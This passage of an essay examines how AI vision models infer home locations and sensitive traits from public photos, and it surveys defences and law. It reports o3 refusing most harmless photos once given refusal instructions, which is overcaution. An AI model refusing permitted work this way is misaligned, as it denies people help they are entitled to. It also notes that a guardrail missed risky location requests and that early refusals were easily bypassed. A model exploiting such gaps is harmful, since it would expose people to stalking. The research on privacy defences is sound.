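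A coarse location tag protects people only if the exact coordinates are removed, and Twitter's older apps kept them in city-tagged tweets. Drakonakis and colleagues found coordinates in 99.9% of the coarsely tagged tweets from before April 2015, but in only 2.85% of those sent after new apps made users choose explicitly whether to include them.

They then ran LPAuditor using only tweets sent at least four weeks after the new apps came out. It found 130 homes, compared with 1,895 when it had each person's full history. By then only 271 of the 2,047 users were still attaching coordinates, and LPAuditor found the homes of nearly half of these 271. The new apps therefore protected people by reducing how many attached coordinates to their tweets. Twitter let users delete old location data but warned that copies might survive elsewhere.

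Drakonakis and colleagues take the drop as a sign that users are cautious about sharing their exact location, but users may also just be leaving the default settings alone. Before 2015, Twitter automatically added coordinates to any tweet tagged with a city. Afterwards, it added them only if the user asked. Evidence from fitness apps suggests that such inertia matters a lot.

### Hidden zones around the home

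Hanne starts most of her half-marathon training runs at her front door. Strava and similar apps let users hide the part of a recorded route near a chosen place by setting up an endpoint privacy zone. *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks* (Hassan, Hussain and Bates, 2018) examined a month of public posts from one popular service, 21 million in all, and found that 16.5% of the 3 million users who posted them had set up such a zone.

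In *From Options to Action*, Ioannou, Aktypi and Athanasopoulos (2026) analysed 197,873 public records from Strava and Garmin Connect. They found hidden zones in use for 14.52% of the Strava records, no higher than the figure eight years earlier. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that use has fallen. The researchers also surveyed 182 people. Some did not know about the privacy features, while others saw no need for them, worried about losing functions or found the settings hard to adjust.

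The zones also protected people less than they appeared to. Hassan and colleagues showed that an attacker could infer hidden places from what the posts still revealed, and found that 95.1% of moderately active users were at risk. The companies adopted the proposed fixes, but in *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away*, Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tested 1.4 million Strava activities and could still discover the protected place for up to 85% of zones. Larger zones were more effective. Dhondt and colleagues proposed six further fixes but acknowledged that these would make the apps less useful.

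Unlike a missing geotag, a hidden zone removes only part of the evidence, and the rest of Hanne's route still leads towards her door. Editing a photo has a similar weakness, since whatever she leaves in the picture can still point to the place.

### Covering up clues

Stripping the EXIF metadata from Hanne's kitchen photo removes the GPS position, but the church tower is still visible through the window. If she blurred the tower, the tram line and the town's name on the recycling bin would remain.

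To measure how much hiding one clue helps, Xu and colleagues had a model pick a clue in each of 172 DoxBench photos, then blurred it or covered it with a white patch. o3 named the right city for 28.6% of the unprotected photos and the right street for 13.4%. Blurring the clue reduced these rates to 24.0% and 10.1%, and the white patch worked about as well.

Removing clues more cleanly makes little difference to how well a model finds the city. Shi and colleagues used software to paint over the revealing details in their 525 outdoor photos. The share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within a kilometre fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, but the share within 25 km fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%. This is consistent with small details mostly revealing the street and general scenery revealing the region.

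Thorough blurring by hand may do better. When Luo and colleagues blurred the location clues in a small set of photos, the share that three models placed within 1,850 feet fell from about 37% to 11% on average. They call this protection limited because some risk remains, which seems a little harsh for a cut of more than two thirds. However, judging by the percentages, they probably used only about 20 photos, and the researchers who did the blurring knew what models look for, while Hanne might not think to hide a clue such as a waste bin.

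Degrading the whole photo is also unreliable. Luo and colleagues added random noise to a photo with two street signs, and o3 misread "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which made its guess about the location less accurate. With more noise, its guess regained some accuracy, apparently because it could no longer read the signs at all and relied on other clues. A photo of an unusual rock formation remained easy to locate even at the heaviest noise they tried.

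### Small changes aimed at the model

An *adversarial perturbation* is a set of small changes to an image chosen to alter a model's answer, unlike random noise, which mostly has no particular effect on it. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would move the answer in the direction they want. They change every pixel a little, recalculate, and repeat. Each change is too small to notice, but together the changes can alter the answer completely.

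*Who Can See Through You?*, from December 2025, uses this technique to stop models from inferring personal attributes. The goal is a picture about which a model replies "unknown" to private questions, such as the owner's income, while still answering ordinary ones, such as what is on the table. The software adjusts the pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = -0.6 \, \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{private question}) + 0.4 \, \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{ordinary question})$$

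The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to refuse private questions, and the second shrinks as it becomes less likely to refuse ordinary ones. Each pixel may change by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255, so a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 114 and 126.

The researchers tested this on 522 images and three older open models. The protection reduced the share of private questions the models answered from between 77% and 94% to between 14% and 25%, and they still answered at least 88% of the ordinary ones. The pictures looked almost unchanged, with a typical change of 4 or 5 brightness levels per pixel (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 35 decibels).

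These figures count all answers, right or wrong. One of the method's best results was an 86% cut in answers about income for pictures without people, but models are bad at guessing income anyway. Stopping a bad guess can still be worthwhile if a landlord might otherwise believe it.

The protection also depends on knowing the adversary's questions and model. On private questions that weren't used to adjust the pixels, the answer rate rose to 32% for one model and 36% for another. A picture protected against one model lost most of its protection against a different one, with a weak effect remaining only between two models of similar design. Hanne can't know which model a stranger will use, and she can't get a copy of GPT-5 or Gemini to calculate the changes.

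Wang and colleagues addressed this problem for location in September 2026. They used GeoCLIP, the system that matches photos to coordinates, as a stand-in for the adversary's model, and altered each photo until GeoCLIP linked it to a false place. A *diffusion model* is an image generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise, and many work on a compressed description of the picture. Wang and colleagues changed that description rather than the pixels directly, so that the generator would produce alterations that looked more natural than speckle.

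This protection did carry over to commercial models. It cut the share of DoxBench photos showing a person at a home that GPT-5 placed within a kilometre from 19.1% to 2.3%. The share fell from 19.4% to 2.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 18.2% to 3.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three raters rated the altered photos above 4.85 out of 5 for looking natural.

The models could still find the general area, however. Gemini placed 46% of the protected photos within 25 km, compared with 61% of the originals, and its median error rose only from 18 km to 26 km. Another model's average error on street views was about 1,900 km. The paper's introduction puts predictions more than 2,500 km from the truth, but the figure of that size in its results measures how far the method moved that model's guesses. To hide the country, the researchers had to repaint houses, trees and plants, and even then GPT-5 named the right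 country for 80% of the photos in a smaller test.

An adversary may also try to remove the protection from a picture. Wang and colleagues ran their protected photos through software that removes perturbations, and Claude then placed 13% of them within a kilometre, up from none. It placed 20% of unprotected photos that closely after the same cleaning. Shrinking and compressing the protected pictures, as many platforms do, raised the share from none to 10%. The researchers conclude that this processing slightly strengthens the defence, which is true of the average error but not of the close guesses that matter most for finding a home. The paper gives the sample as 150 photos, but all of these percentages fit a sample of about 30, so 10% may mean just three photos.

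Newer models are a more lasting threat. Wang and colleagues also tested GeoShield, a pixel-based defence from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 still placed 17.1% of the protected photos within a kilometre, barely fewer than without protection. Wang and colleagues had a reason to want a rival method to do badly, but their explanation is plausible. They say GeoShield was built around older models and works less well on those that reason better. A photo can stay online for many years, and Hanne can't update the protection in copies that other people have saved. Deleting the coordinates avoids this problem, because no future model can read them back from the file.

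### Planting a false clue

Shi and colleagues argue that changing what the picture shows is safer. If a sign in the photo names a different town, every model that reads the sign gets the same wrong information, whatever its internal design. Researchers call this a *semantic edit* because it alters the meaning of something in the scene.

GeoCloak, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, makes one such edit per photo. OpenAI's o3 first lists the clues in the picture and estimates how relevant each is to the location, from 0 to 1. GeoCloak then scores each clue, favouring small ones:

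$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times (1 - \text{share of the picture}) + 0.2 \times \text{relevance}$$

Suppose the church tower in Hanne's photo fills 15% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.9, while the label on the recycling bin fills 1% and has a relevance of 0.6. The tower scores 0.86 and the label 0.91, so GeoCloak edits the label. It makes three versions of the photo: one removes the label, one replaces it, and one adds a misleading clue. It then asks o3 to locate each version and keeps the one that moves the guess farthest.

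Adding a false clue works better than removing a real one, at least against o3. When GeoCloak always removed the clue, o3 still named the right city for 22.1% of the DoxBench photos. The rate was 13.2% when GeoCloak always added a false clue, and 9.4% when it chose the best of the three versions. A model can still use the other clues when one is removed, but a false clue is evidence for the wrong place. The edits also worked against seven models that were not used to choose them.

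*Not Where You Think* uses a more elaborate defence. A model lists the features that would be hard to change, such as the climate and terrain, and picks a false location that shares them. It then plans about three edits per photo that all point to that location, and an image editor makes them. In a photo of a tall ship in San Diego, for example, the defence changed the ship's name, replaced "Berkeley" with "Sydney" on a sign, swapped the American flag for an Australian one and added a faint watermark that named Sydney.

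The next table compares the effect of three defences on one of the stronger models in each study. Wang et al. and Shi et al. count guesses within 1 km and 25 km, while Xu et al. count correct streets and cities. The studies also use different photos, so the drop within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Defence | Model | Street level, before and after | City level, before and after |
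|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image description (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
| One semantic edit (Xu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.1% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 11.8% |
| Several consistent edits (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% → 3.8% | 58.5% → 12.0% |

All three greatly reduce precise guesses, but only the semantic edits do much to hide the city.

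None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and it is unclear how well the semantic edits would work against them. Shi and colleagues examined the photos that the adversary's model still located precisely despite their defence. In 65% of these cases, the model had detected conflicting clues and discarded the false ones. A more capable model should do this more often. But the defender has the easier job, because any plausible wrong place will do, while the adversary has to find the right one. The results give this argument some support, since the defence eliminated about 85% of the precise guesses for both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, even though Gemini 3 Flash located more photos without the defence.

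An adversary who expects a defence does somewhat better. When the models could guess three places for each protected photo, at least one of Gemini 3 Flash's guesses was within a kilometre of the true location for 9.0% of the photos. Part of that increase must come from having more guesses. Xu and colleagues leave adversaries who adapt to GeoCloak for later work.

### What the edits cost

Semantic edits do little visible damage. Twenty volunteers judged 85% of the GeoCloak pictures to be natural photographs, compared with 98% of the originals. The defence from Shi and colleagues scores about 34 decibels on the measure of image similarity, almost as high as the perturbations against attribute inference. But that measure only compares pixels, and changing "Berkeley" to "Sydney" affects very few of them, so the score stays high even though the photo contains a false statement.

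Hanne's friends would see that statement too. She might not mind a false name on a recycling bin, but someone who posts a photo of a protest or a car accident may need people to trust what it shows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use such editing to manipulate a picture's context.

The edits also take time and money. GeoCloak needs three rounds of image generation, about 25 seconds each on a data-centre graphics card, and five or six queries to o3. Shi and colleagues report that their method takes 36 seconds and costs about 6.5 cents per photo. A second version, which plans the edits on the user's computer, costs half as much but protects less well and distorts the picture more. In both versions, a commercial image editor receives the original photo, so Hanne would have to show one company the clues she wants to hide. Shi and colleagues suggest that the whole process could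 eventually run on the user's device.

If only about one Strava user in seven sets up a hidden zone, which takes a single setting, few people are likely to run every photo through an editor. A platform could protect everyone by default, as Twitter eventually did with coordinates. But at 6.5 cents per photo, editing 100 million photos a day would cost $6.5 million a day. The platform would also be falsifying users' pictures unless they had agreed to the edits. Editing Hanne's own posts also wouldn't change the photos that her guests or landlord have published.

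### When the model declines

Providers can have their models refuse to locate photos, which requires no effort from the people in them. In DoxBench, several models gave an address for roughly 80% of the photos, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did so for less than 25% when asked for a single guess, and for even fewer when they reasoned at length first. Opus 4's response rate rose to about 40% when it was asked for three possible places.

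A low answer rate may not reflect a privacy policy. Luo and colleagues counted only replies that contained an address in the required format, so the rest could include both refusals and replies in which the model failed to identify the address. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI and other leading providers have their models refuse some questions about location, but early refusals were easy to get around. Providers also can't enforce refusals when people run open-weight models on their own computers.

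Some companies put a *guardrail* model in front of the main one to screen out unsafe requests. Luo and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a general guardrail from Meta, on their photos, each paired with the question of where it was taken. It labelled them all safe, including photos of identifiable people at their homes. A picture of a front garden and the question "Where is it?" both look harmless, and the risk comes only from what the answer would reveal.

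The researchers then gave three models written instructions that described the DoxBench risk levels and told them to refuse such requests. They also included harmless photos to see whether the models refused too often. The table shows how often each model gave a location before and after the instructions.

| Model | Harmless photos | Person away from home | Home, no person | Person at a home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
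| o3 | 100% → 32% | 92% → 8% | 100% → 2% | 88% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 98% | 96% → 78% | 98% → 78% | 100% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 82% | 88% → 62% | 68% → 4% | 70% → 10% |

o3 stopped locating homes but also refused most of the harmless photos, while GPT-4.1 stayed useful and went on locating more than half of the homes. Luo and colleagues conclude that instructions fail to balance safety with usefulness. Gemini's results are more encouraging than that, because it refused at least 90% of the photos of homes and still answered 82% of the harmless ones. These are also models from 2025, and a provider that trained a model to make this distinction might do better than one that only added instructions.

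The same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it, a harder problem that better judgement about pictures would not solve. Hanne may want to know where she took an old holiday photo, and a stalker may ask the same question about the same picture. The model usually has no reliable way to tell them apart.

A strict rule against revealing locations would make models less useful to blind people. Suppose a blind man gets off a bus at the wrong stop, photographs the street and asks a model what is in front of him. A useful description would include the street sign, the names of the shops and the number on the nearest door, which are also the details a stalker would need to find the place. A provider could limit its models to naming the city. That would satisfy many tourists and frustrate most stalkers, but it wouldn't help the blind man, who already knows what city he is in.

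Defences built into the picture can do similar harm. If a sign in Hanne's photo carries a false name, a blind friend who has a model describe the photo will hear that name. Perturbations can make the description fail altogether. Luo and colleagues applied a fairly strong perturbation to five photos. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had placed some or all of the originals within 1,850 feet, but placed none of the altered versions that closely. However, when asked one ordinary question about each altered photo, such as which lines a passenger could take from the bus stop in the picture, both models got all five wrong.

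## How does the law treat a fact that was inferred?

Altering a photo works against only some models, but a law can forbid an inference regardless of the tool used to make it. Suppose someone gives a vision-language model a dozen of Hanne's public photos and asks where she lives and what her religion is. The model identifies her street from the view through the kitchen window and infers from a parish calendar on the wall that she is an Orthodox Christian.

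Her legal protection depends a lot on who asked. It might be a company that sells tenant background reports to landlords, or a man who found her account and became fixated on her.

### Personal data and sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost anything a computer can do with personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to come from Hanne, and it doesn't have to be secret or even true. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were the trainee's personal data, even though they were the examiner's opinion. A model's guess about Hanne should count as personal data too.

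Her nickname probably doesn't change this. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", and the CJEU has excluded means that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. For a few dollars, AI agents can now name some people from a location track or a forum history. As identification gets cheaper, more pseudonymous material becomes personal data without a change to the law.

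To infer Hanne's address, the company therefore needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override. Her photos being public is not a ground in itself.

Inferring Hanne's religion is harder to justify than inferring her home address. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership, and data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A home address is not on this list, although a stalker could do more harm with Hanne's address than with her religion.

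The answer "Orthodox Christian" plainly reveals a religious belief, but it is less obvious that a photo of a calendar does. The main authority on indirect evidence is the CJEU's 2022 judgment in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and published declarations online that included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". The court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because the name, though not sensitive in itself, can indicate someone's sexual orientation.

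The judges rejected a narrower reading of Article 9 because, as the law firm Wiggin explains, it would have treated some kinds of sensitive data differently from others. The article covers data "revealing" beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might require a more direct link. Hanne's case is simpler than the Lithuanian one because religion comes under "revealing".

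In C-252/21 (2023), the CJEU considered Meta's practice of linking people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. It ruled that such data is sensitive if it can reveal sensitive information, even if that information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to learn it. If the parish calendar belongs to Hanne's flatmate, the company that reported on Hanne can't defend its report by pointing out that it was wrong about her. This seems the right rule, because a false report can lose her a flat as easily as a true one.

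The company's best defence is probably the exception for data a person has "manifestly made public". The judges in the Meta case interpreted this narrowly. Clicking "like" or "share" on a website counted only if the user had explicitly chosen, with full knowledge, to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Hanne chose to publish a photo of her kitchen, but she may not have known that it revealed a religion. Neither judgment dealt with a clue in the background of a photo, though their reasoning favours her. If she had written a caption about Easter at her parish, the company would have a much better argument.

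A good enough model might find a sensitive clue in almost any photo, so a strict reading of these rulings could make it unlawful to store ordinary pictures unless an exception applies. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) already complains that the authorities have interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything". This objection has some force when the law is applied to a platform that merely hosts Hanne's photos, but much less when it is applied to a company that uses a model to infer her religion.

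### When a private person asks

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives examples such as writing letters, keeping addresses and using social networks.

The exemption ends when someone publishes the information for anyone to see. A Swedish church volunteer made a web page about her colleagues, which mentioned that one had injured her foot. In 2003, the CJEU held that this was not a household activity, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In 2014, it also refused the exemption to a Czech man whose security camera filmed the public street outside his home.

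The fixated man therefore loses the exemption if he posts Hanne's address. It is less clear whether he loses it if he keeps the address to himself. The Czech case suggests that watching people outside your own household is not purely personal. But he is looking at pictures that Hanne published, and the preamble treats keeping someone's address as normal private behaviour.

Criminal law suits his case better. Since January 2024, it has been a crime in the Netherlands to obtain or spread someone's identifying details in order to frighten or seriously harass them, with a maximum sentence of two years. Because the offence includes *obtaining* the details, police don't have to wait until he publishes them. But prosecutors must prove his intent, which may be difficult if their only evidence is a question about a photo.

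The household exemption also does not cover companies that provide the means for private people to process data. The provider of a hosted model therefore remains responsible for its own processing of Hanne's photos, even if the man using it is exempt. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider processes the photos.

### Bodies and rooms

The EU's AI Act addresses some inferences about religion more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals and infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face.

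A system that infers Hanne's religion from her face is therefore illegal, with narrow exceptions that include some police uses. The ban doesn't cover inferring it from her calendar, because a calendar is not a characteristic of her body or behaviour. It probably doesn't cover a cross on her necklace either, since jewellery is not part of the body, but this is less clear because software might analyse the cross together with her face.

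The ban also omits health, income and home location. It would not have covered most of the Reddit image test either, because few of the labels came from pictures showing any part of a person. Singling out bodies makes sense because people can't change their faces and inferences from faces often rely on stereotypes. But a landlord who rejects Hanne because of her religion harms her just as much if the evidence was something on the wall rather than her face. For inferences from rooms, she has to rely on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

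The AI Act also exempts individuals from the duties of AI users when they use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The fixated man may therefore be exempt under both laws.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. A draft leaked that month would have limited the strongest protection to data that *directly* reveals a sensitive fact. That change would have undone the Lithuanian ruling, but the Commission dropped the change from the published proposal.

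The published version would instead have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. A company that held the photos from Hanne's nicknamed account might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if one of its customers could identify her. The digital rights network EDRi objected to this in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), because the same dataset could be personal data for one company and not for another.

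White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition.

The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system incidentally. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, excludes sensitive data collected through users' prompts and cases where sensitive data is necessary for the purpose of the processing. Both exclusions would apply to a company that uploads Hanne's photo to learn her religion.

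The May text also requires a developer to prevent a model from using memorised sensitive data to produce outputs if the developer can't reasonably erase that data. This would help if Hanne's religion had been in the training data, but not if a model worked it out from a new photo.

The campaign group noyb is much less reassured, and in *AI* it says the October agreement creates "massive loopholes for AI". The exception may well make it easier to train models on sensitive data, but the limits in the May text give little legal protection to someone who sets out to infer such data.

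None of this is law yet, so the two CJEU judgments still apply unchanged. The Council can start negotiating with the European Parliament only when the Parliament has its own position. noyb's *Ranking* analysed over 1,000 amendments tabled in the Parliament to the privacy rules alone. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because of divisions within its largest party group.

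### California's 1,850 feet

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or preferences. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that a business must disclose such inferences to people who ask, even if it drew them from public records that it need not disclose.

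This would matter for Hanne if she lived in California, because the Act excludes information that a person has made available to the general public. It would probably exclude her photos but not the conclusions a company drew from them. A company could dispute this, since the exclusion became broader after the attorney general's opinion. The California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) also clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it.

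Unlike the GDPR, the Act treats some location data as sensitive. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *AB 1355 Location privacy* (2025), sensitive personal information includes information that reveals a person's precise geolocation, and people can direct a business to limit its use of sensitive information. The Act defines precise geolocation as data that is "derived from a device" and is used, or intended to be used, to locate a person within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet. DoxBench's threshold comes from this definition.

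It is unclear whether the definition covers a location inferred from pixels. Read literally, it could, because the photo comes from a phone, which is a device, and the company uses the photo to locate Hanne. The company only has to intend to locate her, so even a guess that put her on the wrong street might count.

On that reading, the words "derived from a device" would exclude almost nothing, because nearly all digital data comes from some device. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a law some effect, so the phrase is more naturally read as referring to a phone's own record of its position, such as GPS coordinates.

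Another definition in the same Act gives the literal reading some support. The California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) made neural data sensitive but excluded anything inferred from non-neural information. The geolocation definition has no such exclusion, though legislators evidently know how to write one. The narrower reading still seems slightly more likely, but no court appears to have settled the matter.

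Hanne would keep some protection even under the narrower reading. A postal address is personal information no matter how the company obtained it, and an inferred religion would probably count as sensitive. She would mainly lose the right to limit what the company does with her location.

The Act applies only to businesses, so it doesn't cover the fixated man. A business is covered only if it has annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A small company that sells a photo-location tool might not meet any of these conditions. The Act also doesn't cover the Los Angeles police, who have bought access to Raven.

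### Visits to clinics and churches

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has used this power against companies in the large market for phone locations. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told a California hearing that data brokers hold records on about 500 million mobile devices (Snow (2026), in *Location Information and the Threat to Civil Rights*).

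In January 2024 the data broker X-Mode agreed to stop selling sensitive location data. According to the FTC, X-Mode had offered a client lists of people who had visited certain kinds of medical offices around Columbus, Ohio. In a December 2024 case against another broker, Gravy Analytics, the FTC went further and treated selling *inferences* about people's health, politics and religion as an unfair practice in its own right. The Gravy Analytics case is the closest American precedent for what the tenant-screening company did to Hanne.

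The precedent may not be strong. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the charge that Gravy had sold location data without proper consent but dissented on the inferences. In his view, the law can restrict how a company gets people's data but does not limit the conclusions a company may draw from lawfully acquired data. Ferguson became the FTC's chair the following month.

If he is right, the FTC could do little for Hanne, because nobody took her photos without permission. The opposing argument is that she can't reasonably avoid the injury, since she can't check every picture for every clue a model might use. The older cases help her only if the inference itself is unfair, not just the way a company collected the data.

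Judges have also disagreed about uncertain inferences. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against the data broker Kochava, partly because phone locations reveal sensitive facts only by inference. He thought the possibility of error made the invasion of privacy less serious, whereas the CJEU considers it irrelevant to whether data is sensitive. The judge later allowed a more detailed complaint to proceed.

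### Is existing law enough?

On paper, Hanne has a strong case in Europe against the tenant-screening company. The company must normally tell her within a month that it has her data, show her what it inferred if she asks, and compensate her if it harmed her by breaking the law. Regulators have already applied these rules to public photos. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. The fine required no new statute, which is a fair point for those who think existing law is enough.

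But enforcement can be weak. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the company maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. If a company has no offices or assets in Europe, a regulator may struggle to collect a fine or stop the processing.

Hanne also has to find out that the inference happened. According to Privacy International, most people may not know that AI tools can work out where their photos were taken. If Hanne doesn't know, she is unlikely to ask a tenant-screening company what it inferred from a photo of her kitchen. A company willing to break Article 9 may not send her the required notice either.

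For companies in Europe, the gap in accountability is therefore more in detection and enforcement than in the law's definitions. A new ban on inferring religion from photos of rooms would prohibit conduct that is already illegal, and it wouldn't help Hanne find out what the company did. Regulators could inspect screening companies without waiting for complaints. Providers could also record whose photos their models analysed, so that people could check, but they would then have to identify the people in the photos, including those who post under a nickname.
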